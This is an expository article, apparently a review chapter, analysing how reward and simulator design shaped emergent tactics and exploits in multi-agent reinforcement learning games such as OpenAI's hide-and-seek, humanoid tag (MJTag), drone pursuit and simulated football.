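An agent can grab or lock only objects that are close by and in front of it. It observes other agents and objects only when they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone ahead of it, but its 30 range sensors measure distances in all directions.

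A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, during which the seekers cannot move and the hiders can run away or rearrange the arena.

### One reward for the whole team

Agents receive no reward during the preparation phase. After it, each hider receives +1 at each step if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight, and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite. The only other reward term is a penalty of −10 for an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square. This penalty makes the game slightly general-sum, because the other team gains nothing from it.

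The hiders do most of their building before rewards begin. This is worthwhile because, with a discount factor of 0.998, a reward 96 steps away keeps 83 per cent of its value. Measured from the first step, the hiders' total discounted reward is about 103 if they stay hidden once rewards begin and about −103 if they are in view throughout.

One visible hider lowers the whole team's reward, so the reward penalizes carelessness by any member. Agents can be careless without this shared penalty, as Fanti (2023) shows in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*. In Fanti's two-dimensional game, teams of two tried to stay alive inside a shrinking safe zone, and a teammate's death did not directly reduce the team's reward. One member of each team often died early outside the zone while the other survived much longer. Fanti trained for only 10 million steps, a tiny fraction of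 the hide-and-seek training, but undertraining does not fully explain the carelessness, which was less common at 4 million steps than at 10 million.

Fanti also ran a version without teams, in which two agents each received a reward of 1 for every step they were alive and the match ended as soon as one died. Killing the opponent therefore also ended the winner's rewards. The agents learned not to attack each other, although Fanti had intended this version to be more competitive than one that continued until both were dead.

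### The scale of the training

Baker and colleagues trained the hiders and seekers by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that penalises large changes to the policy in a single update. All agents shared one set of network weights, but each acted on its own observations. Agents with separate weights also developed all six strategies described below, but needed more games to do so.

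A second network, used only in training, estimated how well each situation would turn out. It received the full state of the arena, including what the agents could not see. When the researchers restricted it to the agents' view, the agents never got past the third strategy with the same amount of computing.

Batch size, the amount of play used for each policy update, also mattered. The standard batch was 64,000 chunks of ten steps each. With that batch and 1.6 million network weights, the agents reached the fourth strategy after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion simulated steps, which took 34 hours. Halving the batch to 32,000 slowed training but barely changed the number of games needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach the fourth strategy within the allotted number of games, according to OpenAI's post about the experiment, though they might have with more training.

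The rules, reward and physics were the same in all of these runs, so a designer who had tested the objective only with small batches would not have seen the later tactics or the exploit that came with them.

### Six strategies

The table shows roughly how many games the agents had played when each strategy appeared. The first five figures come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

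| Strategy | Team | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | 458 million |

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. The hiders then learned to use the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls and lock them in place, which kept the seekers out. They often divided the work, with each hider bringing its own box.

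The seekers responded by dragging a ramp to the fort, climbing it and jumping inside. The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to find a defence. They moved the ramps to the edge of the play area before the seekers could move, locked them there and built their fort a safe distance away.

Baker and colleagues expected the autocurriculum to end at this point, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. No new strategy appeared for about 270 million games, more than twice as many as the agents had already played. The seekers then began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the fort. A designer who stopped the run at 300 million games could reasonably have concluded that the behaviour was stable.

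The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building. One or two hiders often did not have time to finish this, so the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. Larger teams locked more boxes during preparation, but not in proportion to their size. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

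Reward is a poor guide to progress in a contest like this, so the researchers also recorded how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. These measurements changed when the strategies did. For example, the number of boxes locked during preparation rose when the hiders learned to defend against surfing. But the measurements alone could not have revealed a new strategy. Box surfing only slightly increased box movement, and someone had to watch the games to see what the seekers were doing.

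### Running away behind a shield

The hiders' simplest exploit was to run away from the seekers. Dharna and colleagues describe early versions of the arena with an unlimited floor, where hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The reward did not penalize this because it depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider, not on where the hider was.

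Accounts differ on how common the behaviour was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. OpenAI, in a caption repeated by the technology site Packt Hub, refers to a box instead of a wall and says that hiders learned the trick only in rare cases. The object was probably one of the elongated boxes, which look like walls. The two accounts of frequency are compatible if hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but it worked reliably in those runs.

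The designers put walls around the play area and added a penalty of 10 for leaving it. A hider loses 1 point for each step it is seen, so a hider that expects the penalty scores higher by being seen inside the play area than by staying hidden outside it.

The penalty was probably more important than Dharna and colleagues suppose. They treat it as an extra precaution in case the agents got past the walls, but Baker and colleagues report randomly varying whether there were exterior walls. In games without them, the penalty would have been the only thing keeping the hiders in.

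Hiders in some later experiments carried a box as a shield while running around inside the play area. This is an ordinary tactic by all three questions of the exploit-or-tactic test. Carrying a shield became an exploit only when the hiders also had unlimited space, which no real game of hide-and-seek offers.

### Ramps through the wall

The hiders also found a way to remove ramps from the play area. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the simulator let it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Inverse also describes hiders pushing ramps through the outside walls. Here the flaw was in the simulated contact between solid objects, which should have stopped the ramp at the wall.

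This exploit has the same purpose as locking the ramps at the edge of the arena, but it works better because the seekers can't use a ramp outside the walls. They can still climb a locked ramp, and they later used locked ramps to get onto boxes, which Quanta Magazine notes were too high to climb without one.

Baker and colleagues do not describe a repair to the contact physics. In the simpler quadrant arena, which has one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp, they used a different rule that gave agents a negative reward for taking an object outside the environment as well as for leaving it themselves. This rule would discourage agents from pushing a ramp through the wall but would not prevent it, so it would work only as long as the penalty outweighed the benefit of removing the ramp.

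In the quadrant version, when hiders could neither lock a ramp nor gain from discarding it, they pulled it into the room with them and then blocked the doors with the boxes. In one game, a hider fetched the ramp while its partner dragged a box out of a corner and passed it across.

In a tweet that Tech Monitor reproduces, OpenAI reported that seekers could also exploit ramps, launching themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. It is harder to say how unrealistic this is, since a person who runs up a ramp fast enough also leaves the ground at the top.

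### Is box surfing a bug in the physics engine?

Baker and colleagues and OpenAI both attribute box surfing to the way agents move. The move action applies a force to the agent's body whether or not it is on the ground, so an agent that is standing on a box and grabbing it can take the box along. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation but call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. OpenAI's less detailed announcement on Twitter, quoted by The Sociable, may have encouraged this reading by describing agents using tools to "break our simulated physics".

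A little mechanics shows why this is impossible for a real body. Someone who stands on a box and grips it has only the box to push against. To get a forward force F on their own body, they have to push the box backwards with an equal force. Since the grip holds person and box together, the two forces cancel and the pair stays where it is. In the hide-and-seek arena, the action supplies F from nowhere, with no opposite push on anything. If m is the agent's mass, M the box's mass and f the friction between the box and the floor, then whenever F is greater than f the pair accelerates at

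a = (F − f) / (m + M).

The engine correctly calculates this motion from the force it receives. The flaw is in the move action, which the designers defined without requiring an agent to push against something. Baker and colleagues similarly list surfing as an example of agents exploiting the environment's design, and mention inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately. Surfing is still a physics exploit, but fixing MuJoCo would not have removed it. The designers would have had to change the action, for instance by switching off the force when an agent is on top of a box or by applying the opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on.

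They did neither, and the only fix came from the hiders, who learned to lock the boxes. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing but found it exciting. Whether surfing counts as an exploit clearly depends on whether the test is the designer's approval or physical realism. The paper presents surfing as the fifth strategy and also lists it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid.

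Two of the six strategies in the main result, surfing and the defence against it, exist only because agents can push themselves along in mid-air. With a realistic move action, agents in the same arena might have stopped at four strategies, as Baker and colleagues had originally expected, or they might have found a different fifth strategy that surfing made unnecessary.

### What happens with less variety

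Baker and colleagues describe the sequence of strategies as fairly robust as long as the arena varies enough from game to game. They tested this by removing sources of variation while keeping the batch size constant.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
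| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Most of the drop in the number of strategies came from removing the walls. With random walls, fixing the team size and the number and shapes of the boxes did not change the number of strategies. Without walls, matches between one hider and one seeker produced only two strategies. These were the usual first two, chasing and fort building, when starting positions were fixed, but when they were random, the hider learned to run about behind a box instead of building a fort.

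Removing the walls makes games more alike, but it also takes away surfaces that a hider can build against, which weakens the table as evidence for the value of variety. A fort against a wall needs fewer boxes than one in the open, so a lone hider without walls may not have time to finish a fort unless the boxes always start in the same places. That would also explain why larger teams still reached four strategies without walls. Training with fixed walls would help to separate the two effects. The quadrant version comes close, since its interior walls are fixed and only the doors move. Agents there went through the first four strategies.

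Smaller design changes could also greatly increase the amount of training the agents needed. Examples include changing the minimum number of elongated boxes and giving each agent its own lock instead of one that the team shares. The agents' tactics therefore depend on more than the reward for hiding.

### Adding food

Baker and colleagues also tested whether a second reward would change where hiders built. They put five food pellets near the centre of the arena. Hiders could earn +1 per step for each pellet that had a hider close to it, but only after the preparation phase and while every hider was out of sight. These conditions were meant to stop hiders from simply running to the food. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food and eat inside it. Their food consumption fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the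 seekers discovered ramps, and rose again once the hiders could defend against ramps.

A harder version made each pellet vanish when a hider came near and reappear somewhere else in a central square. The hiders now needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square, and whether they built one depended on its size:

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | Result |
|---|---|
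| One sixth | Large fort after 1.5 × 10¹⁰ training samples |
| One fifth | Large fort after 4.5 × 10¹⁰ training samples |
| One quarter | Small fort for protection only; hiders ignore the food |

Going from one sixth to one fifth increased the area by 44 per cent and tripled the training required. At one quarter, the hiders built a fort that protected only themselves. The food reward was the same in all three cases, so a reward that guides behaviour well in one layout can have no visible effect in a slightly larger one.

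### Guarding food by trapping the seekers

In a third variant, the researchers dropped the reward for hiding. They scattered 50 food pellets over a central square whose sides were two thirds as long as the arena's, and gave three hiders seven elongated boxes to protect the food from two seekers. Each pellet a seeker collected earned every seeker +3 and every hider −3. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they could not move for the last 60, when the seekers collected food. After the preparation phase, a hider also received −1 for being too close to the outer wall, which was meant to keep the hiders near the food.

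Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders went to the seekers during the preparation phase, pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. As soon as the two had finished, the third fetched a box to close the trap without blocking their way out. The hiders learned to use two elongated boxes so that the seekers could not escape.

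Trapping the seekers in a corner takes less wall than building a fort around all the food. The fort would need four sides, each two thirds as long as a side of the arena, for a total of about 2.7 times the arena's side length. In a corner, the arena's walls already form two sides of the enclosure, and the hiders have to close off only enough space for two seekers. Either plan would keep the seekers from the food, and the reward is the same for both.

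The trap was possible because the rule that immobilised the seekers stopped them from moving themselves but did not anchor them to the floor. The hiders could therefore push them around like boxes. Anchoring the seekers until the preparation phase ended, or placing them in the arena only then, would have prevented this.

The researchers tried different versions of the penalty for being near a wall, and under each version the hiders learned to trap the seekers.

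| Penalty for hiders near the wall | Training samples needed | How the hiders did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase only | 7 × 10¹⁰ | The hiders built the trap and got out |
| Throughout the game | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | The hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed but did not change the result. The penalty depends on where the hiders are, but the trap works because of where the seekers are. When the penalty applied only after preparation, the hiders could finish the trap and leave before the penalty began. When it applied from the start, they used a box to push the seekers from a distance. The hiders also had little reason to avoid a few penalties of 1, because each hider would lose 150 points if the seekers ate everything.

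Penalising the hiders throughout the game delayed the discovery of the trap but did not prevent it. A run that stopped at 10¹¹ samples would have produced the trap in the first two versions but not in the third, so a designer with that training budget could have wrongly concluded that the penalty had solved the problem.

Whether the trap counts as an exploit is debatable. It would work with real bodies and it does protect the food, but players in a human game would probably object to being shoved into a corner while the rules forbade them to move. Baker and colleagues call the strategy efficient and completely surprising, and present it as evidence of emergent complexity rather than a failure of the objective.

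### Are the winning tactics general skills?

Baker and colleagues used five single-agent tasks in the same simulated world to test whether agents that build forts in hide-and-seek had learned something general about building or only how to win that game. For every task except counting, they took a policy trained on hide-and-seek, reset its final layer and trained the policy further on the new task. For counting, they froze the policy and trained only a new output on top of it.

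The baselines were untrained networks and agents trained with count-based exploration. This method gives an agent a reward of 0.1/√N(s) for reaching a state s that it has visited N(s) times, which encourages it to seek out states it has rarely visited.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes went left or right after they disappear behind walls | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
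| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

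The last result is the most telling, since hiders had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI concludes that the agents can position objects precisely but cannot use this skill in another setting without a lot of further training. Baker and colleagues believe that the skills are entangled with the rest of what the network has learned. They suggest that the three modest gains came from reusing the network's representation of the arena, not whole skills. The test may underestimate what the agents had learned, because resetting the final layer discards the last step from representation to action. The differences are also small, and most are based on three training runs.

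Trained agents coped much better with larger versions of hide-and-seek than with new tasks using the same objects. When the researchers, without retraining the agents, raised the number of hiders from a maximum of three to between four and six, or the number of ramps from two to three or four, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. Extra boxes made even less difference. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Quanta Magazine that it is unclear whether such projects aim to fit agents to one niche or to give them a general ability to deal with unfamiliar situations. On this evidence, the hide-and-seek agents are closer to being fitted to one niche.

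Count-based exploration did not produce agents with general building skills either. Agents moved boxes a lot when the count covered only the boxes' positions, but much less when it covered everything an agent could observe, so the designer had to decide in advance which features were worth exploring. Baker and colleagues argue that competition needs less of this guidance, although their results depended on carefully chosen walls, box shapes and locks.

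The researchers also tested policies saved during each of the six strategies on the five tasks. Later policies did not do better on every task, which they should have done if winning tactics were general skills. Performance on lock and return rose steadily, and the policy from the sixth stage did 20 per cent better than the one from the first, which suggests that the agents' memory and navigation had improved. But on counting, the policy from the first stage did best, and later ones lost the ability. Performance on the two construction tasks had little relation to the stage of training, and a policy from before the agents had built any forts did about as well as one that had learned all six strategies.

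## Tag between simulated humanoids

The hide-and-seek agents were spheres, so they could not stumble or fall. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) gave their agents humanoid bodies and trained them to play tag. They built the environment, MJTag, to teach agile movement. A robot trained on a fixed reward for walking tends to stop improving once it finds a gait that scores well, and they hoped that an opponent that kept improving would prevent this. The agents learned to sprint, dodge, lunge and dive, although the reward had no terms for these movements. It is less clear whether they learned to play tag, because a tag in MJTag does not require touch.

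### The match and its reward

Two simulated copies of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motors, share a flat arena. MuJoCo computes the physics 200 times a second, and the policy sends commands to the motors 50 times a second. One network controls both agents, and its input includes the agent's current role. The match ends in a tag when the agents come within 0.5 metres of each other horizontally. It also ends if either agent falls or leaves the arena, or if time runs out. An agent counts as fallen when its torso tilts more than 70 degrees or its pelvis drops below 0.5 metres.

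At each step, agent i receives

rᵢ = w_fall · fallᵢ + limᵢ + σᵢ (w_tag · tag + gap), where

- fallᵢ is −1 if agent i falls or leaves the arena and 0 otherwise, with a weight w_fall of 10;
- limᵢ is a small penalty for pushing joints to their limits;
- tag is 1 at the moment of a tag and 0 otherwise, with a weight w_tag of 5;
- gap is −0.001 (d_t − d_{t−1}), where d_t is the horizontal distance between the agents in metres;
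- σᵢ is +1 for the pursuer and −1 for the evader.

Leaving out the two small terms, a match can end in four ways:

| End of the match | Pursuer | Evader | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evader falls or leaves | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Pursuer falls or leaves | −10 | 0 | −10 |

### Why a cornered evader stays on its feet

An evader that cannot get past the pursuer has an expected loss of 5 from being tagged. It could end the match first by dropping to the floor or stepping out of the arena, but it would lose 10 either way. Falling would be better than being tagged only if w_fall were below 5. At a weight of 4, training would probably teach the evader to collapse whenever the pursuer got close. The threshold is lower if the evader might still escape. With a 60 per cent chance of being tagged, its expected loss from staying up is 3, so falling would be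 better only at a weight below 3. Discounting lowers the threshold further, because the fall would be immediate and the tag is still some steps away.

Agents have found this kind of escape in an earlier chase task. In *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training* (Tang, Tan and Harada, 2020), a simulated four-legged robot pursued a moving point. When the point's reward was the negative of the chaser's, the point learned to run straight at the chaser, because ending the episode early stopped its losses from accumulating. In MJTag, only the joint-limit penalty can keep growing during a match. An evader would have to lose more than 5 through this penalty before being tagged early became attractive.

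The weights also determine which risks are worth taking. Suppose an evader will certainly be tagged unless it tries a violent dodge, which will either get it away for good or make it fall. The dodge is worth trying if the chance of a fall is below one half. Now suppose a pursuer will run out of time unless it lunges, and will fall if the lunge misses. The lunge is worth trying only if its chance of success, p, is above 2/3, because 5p − 10(1 − p) must be positive. The reward therefore justifies a greater risk of falling for the evader than for the pursuer.

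### When the other agent falls

An agent receives no reward when its opponent falls. If the evader falls, the match ends before the pursuer can earn 5 for a tag. An evader whose pursuer falls does as well as one that survives until time runs out. An evader therefore benefits from making a dangerous pursuer fall, while a pursuer has no reason to knock over an evader it can tag.

The fall penalty makes the game general-sum, as the penalty for leaving the arena does in hide-and-seek. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) uses a drone tag game with the same structure, which is zero-sum except that each drone receives its own penalty for leaving a circular area. Hogg and colleagues could have kept MJTag zero-sum by giving the other agent +10 for a fall, but a pursuer would then get twice as much reward for knocking the evader down as for tagging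 it.

The drawback is that both agents can do well by avoiding risk. The pursuer does better by chasing than by standing still only if it tags the evader more than twice as often as it falls, so a clumsy pursuer should let time run out. This does not seem to have held training back, since Hogg and colleagues report that the pursuer won too easily.

### The distance reward

Without discounting, the distance term has the form of potential-based shaping, so over a whole match the pursuer's total from it is

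0.001 (d₀ − d_T),

where d₀ is the distance at the start and d_T the distance at the end. A pursuer that starts 5 metres away and makes a tag at 0.5 metres collects 0.0045, less than a thousandth of its reward for the tag. It would have to close a gap of 5 kilometres to earn as much from the distance term as from one tag.

A term this small cannot change which outcome an agent prefers. It may still help early in training, when tags are rare and little else shows whether a movement helped the chase. Hogg and colleagues do not report a run without it, so its effect on learning is unknown.

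### Choosing opponents and roles

Every 2,500 rounds of training, the program adds a frozen copy of the policy to a league with room for 32. The league also contains a scripted opponent that sends no commands to its motors. The program chooses each opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the learner's win rate against it. An opponent that the learner beats 10 per cent of the time therefore comes up 81 times as often as one that it beats 90 per cent of the time. This method, prioritised fictitious self-play, comes from AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II.

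Hogg and colleagues do not compare the squared rule with other ways of choosing opponents, but two drone projects do. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) chose opponents uniformly at random 70 per cent of the time and by the squared rule the rest of the time. They scored each method by the win rate of its weaker role, pursuer or evader, against the other methods' final policies. The mixture scored 0.59, purely uniform sampling scored 0.40, and training against only the latest opponent scored 0.27.

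In *AgilePE*, by contrast, policies that trained against only the latest opponent had the best average result in both roles when all methods had equal training data, although prioritised sampling produced better pursuers than uniform sampling did. The comparison used two runs per method. The winning method also showed signs of forgetting. Against one fixed evader, its pursuers kept the target in view 73 and 71 per cent of the time after 10,000 updates, but only 54 and 43 per cent at the end. The best sampling rule seems to depend on the task and on the opponents used for testing.

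Prioritised sampling can also include an easy opponent too rarely in training. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used one difficulty score for three scripted evaders, which hovered, circled or flew figures of eight. As the pursuer improved against the moving evaders, the score fell and the pursuer met the hovering one less often. The final pursuer was worse at catching a drone that hovered in place. Giving the hovering evader its own score solved the problem.

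MJTag needed a second sampling rule because pursuing was much easier than evading. When roles were assigned equally, the pursuer improved much faster and won consistently after several hundred rounds, which left the evader with little useful feedback. Hogg and colleagues start the learner with a 50 per cent chance of being the evader. After each round, the program raises this chance by 5 percentage points if fewer than half of the matches ran out of time, and lowers it otherwise. This gives the learner more practice in the weaker role without changing the rules or the reward. In their comparison, it kept the two roles much more evenly matched.

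### A rating that levels off

Hogg and colleagues trained the policy for 40,000 rounds, or 3.9 billion steps, about two and a half years of simulated play. To measure progress, they had each saved policy play 4,096 matches against earlier ones, with roles assigned at random. The policy's Elo rating rose steeply for about 5,000 rounds and then stayed near 1200. The untrained policy's rating is fixed at 0, so a rating of 1200 corresponds to an expected score of 99.9 per cent against it.

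The agents kept changing after the plateau began. The pursuer from about round 19,000 beat earlier evaders more often than its predecessors had. Evaders improved against earlier pursuers between rounds 12,000 and 16,000 and again between 39,000 and 43,000. Hogg and colleagues interpret this as the advantage shifting back and forth between the two roles. The rating can hide such changes because it combines both roles, so a policy that gets better at pursuing and worse at evading may keep the same rating. Separate ratings for each role would show whether this happened.

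The early rise is also hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how a fall counts in the rated matches. If a fall counts as a win for the other agent, much of the rise may come from learning to stay upright. Making an opponent fall would then also raise an agent's rating, although it earns no training reward.

All of these results come from one random seed, in simulation on flat ground. Hogg and colleagues do not define a measure of agility or compare the policy with one trained by imitation or on a conventional walking reward. They do show that the pursuer and evader favour different velocities after league training, so the single network learned to move differently in each role. Runs with other seeds are needed to tell whether the later shifts are typical.

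### Tagging without touching

In MJTag, the pursuer only has to come within half a metre of the other player. The rule ignores height and does not require contact, so ducking under an outstretched arm cannot itself prevent a tag. Hogg and colleagues list ducking among the learned skills, but it can help only indirectly, for instance as part of a quick turn.

Hogg and colleagues also report tackling. Because the match ends when the two humanoids come within half a metre of each other, a tackle can involve little more than contact between outstretched limbs, and the pursuer earns the same reward of 5 whether or not it makes contact. They acknowledge that this proximity rule may make the game easier than real tag and that it limits the role of deliberate contact.

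The rule also lets a pursuer dive at the evader without being penalized for the fall, as long as it makes the tag. If it comes within range before its torso tilts past 70 degrees, it earns 5 and the match ends before it hits the ground, whereas a miss loses it 10. The reward for a successful dive therefore ignores how hard the landing would have been, which would matter a great deal on a real robot. Such a dive passes the first of the three questions for telling a tactic from an exploit, since Hogg and colleagues present diving as a skill, but a referee of real tag would not count a tag by a pursuer that stopped 40 centimetres short. Letting the simulation run for another second after a tag, with the fall penalty still in force, would penalize the pursuer for a bad landing.

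A distance threshold can also be too strict. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues defined a capture as bringing the centres of two drones within 0.1 metres, and their simulator let the drones pass through each other. When real drones approach horizontally, their propeller guards can touch before the centres are that close, so the team raised the threshold to 0.15 metres for the physical flights.

### Odd movements that might be exploits

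The humanoids often move strangely. Hogg and colleagues train them without a motion prior, which would keep their movements close to recorded human movement. The researchers suspect that some of the odd movements exploit how the simulator calculates contact. Others may be bad play that training has not removed, and the researchers have not yet determined which are which.

The win rate alone cannot show whether a movement is an exploit or a good tactic, because both help an agent win. Researchers could run the same policies with different friction and contact settings, or in another simulator. A movement that wins only under the original settings is probably an exploit. They could also suppress a movement and see whether the agent wins less often. If it does not, the movement was probably a harmless habit. Requiring real touch for a tag would not remove the difficulty and might add to it,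 since the reward would then depend on the simulated contact.

### Other ways to set up a chase

MJTag's agents have to learn balance and strategy together. By contrast, *Lifelike Agility and Play in Quadrupedal Robots* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gave two four-legged robots ready-made movement skills before teaching them tag. *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (Li and Zhao, 2026) replaced catching with aiming.

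| Project | Agents | What counts as success for the pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Hogg and colleagues | Two humanoids | Coming within 0.5 m, ignoring height |
| Tang and colleagues | Four-legged robot and moving point | Coming within 0.5 m |
| Han and colleagues | Two four-legged robots | Coming within 0.6 m |
| Sánchez Roncero and colleagues | Two drones | Bringing the centres within 0.1 m |
| *AgilePE* | Two drones | Keeping the evader in view within 3 m |
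| Li and Zhao | One to three ground robots against one | Aiming at the opponent from a set distance |

Tang and colleagues modelled the evader as a moving point that floats at a fixed height, so it cannot fall or exploit contact with the ground. They capped its speed slightly below the chaser's, because otherwise it could escape by moving in a straight line. But its commands set its speed directly, so it can stop instantly from 2 metres per second, which no robot with mass could do. Some evaders learned to wait for the chaser, dodge and let it run past. The chaser may therefore have trained against dodges that a real opponent could not perform.

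After the evader learned to run into the chaser, Tang and colleagues changed the evader's reward to d_t − d_{t−1}, the increase in distance at each step. While training evaders, they also let the episode continue if the chaser fell, so that the evader could keep gaining distance. This deliberately rewards the evader for making the chaser fall, whereas an MJTag evader gains only safety when the chaser falls.

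Hogg and colleagues consider this set-up closer to following a goal than to self-play, although the evaders did learn. A chaser trained against several evaders caught previously unseen ones 98 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a chaser trained against only one. The single evader had specialised in dodging sideways, and its chaser had learned to counter this with speed but could not turn sharply.

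Han and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a Labrador's recorded movements and a second one to cross obstacles. They then froze both and trained a third network, which chose only a direction and a speed. The winner received +1 and the loser −1, and both received 0 if time ran out. The reward could be zero-sum because the first two networks already handled balance. Freezing them also leaves much less scope for finding strange gaits that exploit the simulator. However, as Hogg and colleagues point out, the robot learns from the game where to go, but not new ways to move.

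Han and colleagues also gave the evader a flag to reach. If it came within 0.3 metres of the flag, the two robots swapped roles and the flag reappeared elsewhere. The chaser learned to give up when it could not catch the evader before it reached the flag, and to wander until the next flag appeared. Giving up made more sense than it would in plain tag because the chaser was about to become the evader. Both robots also pounced on the opponent or the flag at the last moment.

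The researchers used the same (1 − p)² rule for opponents, and Elo ratings kept improving across 40 policies saved an hour apart. They also ran matches with physical robots, but fixed the commanded speed at 0.5 metres per second because the arena was small and faster play was unsafe. These matches therefore test the choice of direction more than the full policy.

In *AgilePE*, a pursuer drone tries to keep an evader drone in view, and there is no capture. While the evader is in view at a distance of d metres, the pursuer receives 6 − d per step and the evader receives 6 + d. Otherwise, the pursuer receives 0 and the evader receives 12. Before safety penalties, the two rewards always add up to 12, so both drones lose future reward if the flight ends early. This removes the incentive that led Tang and colleagues' evader to run into the chaser.

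Both drones also receive a penalty of 100 (1.2 − d) per step when they are less than 1.2 metres apart. Moving from 1.2 to 1.1 metres adds 0.1 to the pursuer's reward but subtracts 10, so ramming lowers its reward overall. *AgilePE* lists the pursuer's keeping its distance among the emergent behaviours, but this penalty directly encourages it. The evader's darting behind the pursuer is more clearly emergent, since the reward specifies being out of view but not how to get there. In ten real flights without a crash, the pursuer kept the evader in view 64 per cent of the time, the same as in simulation.

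Sánchez Roncero and colleagues still counted captures made at closing speeds above 1.5 metres per second, but reduced the pursuer's bonus for them. At 2 metres per second, only 22 per cent of the bonus remains. In 24 recorded captures with real drones, the median closing speed was 0.73 metres per second and the highest was 1.68. A similar reduction could discourage MJTag's pursuer from dives that would be dangerous on a physical robot. Each drone is also penalised only for its own exit from the arena. If its opponent leaves, the training program fills in an estimate of the reward the drone would still have earned, so it has little to gain or lose from driving the other out.

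In laser tag, Li and Zhao reward attackers for pointing the laser at the opponent and keeping a preferred distance, and penalise them by 10 for hitting an obstacle, leaving the area or having a teammate in the line of fire. They reward the opponent for keeping its distance and staying out of the laser's aim. The rewards do not include hits, which Li and Zhao measured only in testing. The proxy worked reasonably well. The policy averaged 48.6 sustained hits per match, compared with 44.0 for a conventional controller that also had exact position information, and it collided with obstacles in 10 per cent of matches instead of 34 per cent.

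Players tag by aiming instead of touching, so the robots do not need to collide, and Li and Zhao ran the game on real robots. But the aiming reward depends only on angles, so an attacker earns as much for pointing at an opponent behind an obstacle as for pointing at one in the open. The opponent also gets no reward for taking cover, one of the most useful tactics in ordinary laser tag.

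## Team football in simulation

In humanoid tag, one agent plays against another. In football, each agent also has a teammate, and a reward for goals does not distinguish between their contributions. A player can help by passing, running into space or leaving the ball to its teammate, and any goal that results comes many steps later. Two linked studies from the AI company DeepMind examined whether such teamwork develops without being rewarded directly. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) trained teams of two with very simple bodies. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) moved the game to humanoids. Some newer projects have used larger teams, and others have run learned football policies on physical robots, which the 2021 policies were not fit to control.

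### Two-a-side with simple bodies

Each player in the 2019 environment is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. It chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds. A match lasts up to 45 seconds and ends with the first goal.

Liu and colleagues simplified the rules to keep play moving. Players pass through one another, so they cannot foul. When the ball leaves the pitch, the program moves it a short random distance back towards the centre, without penalising anyone.

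Each player's reward has four terms:

- a reward when its team scores;
- a penalty when its team concedes;
- its own speed towards the ball, which counts as zero when it moves away;
- the ball's speed towards the centre of the opponents' goal.

The two speeds are shaping rewards. If r_j is one of the four terms, α_j its weight and γ_j its discount factor, the player maximises the expected value of

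Σ_j α_j Σ_t γ_jᵗ r_j(t).

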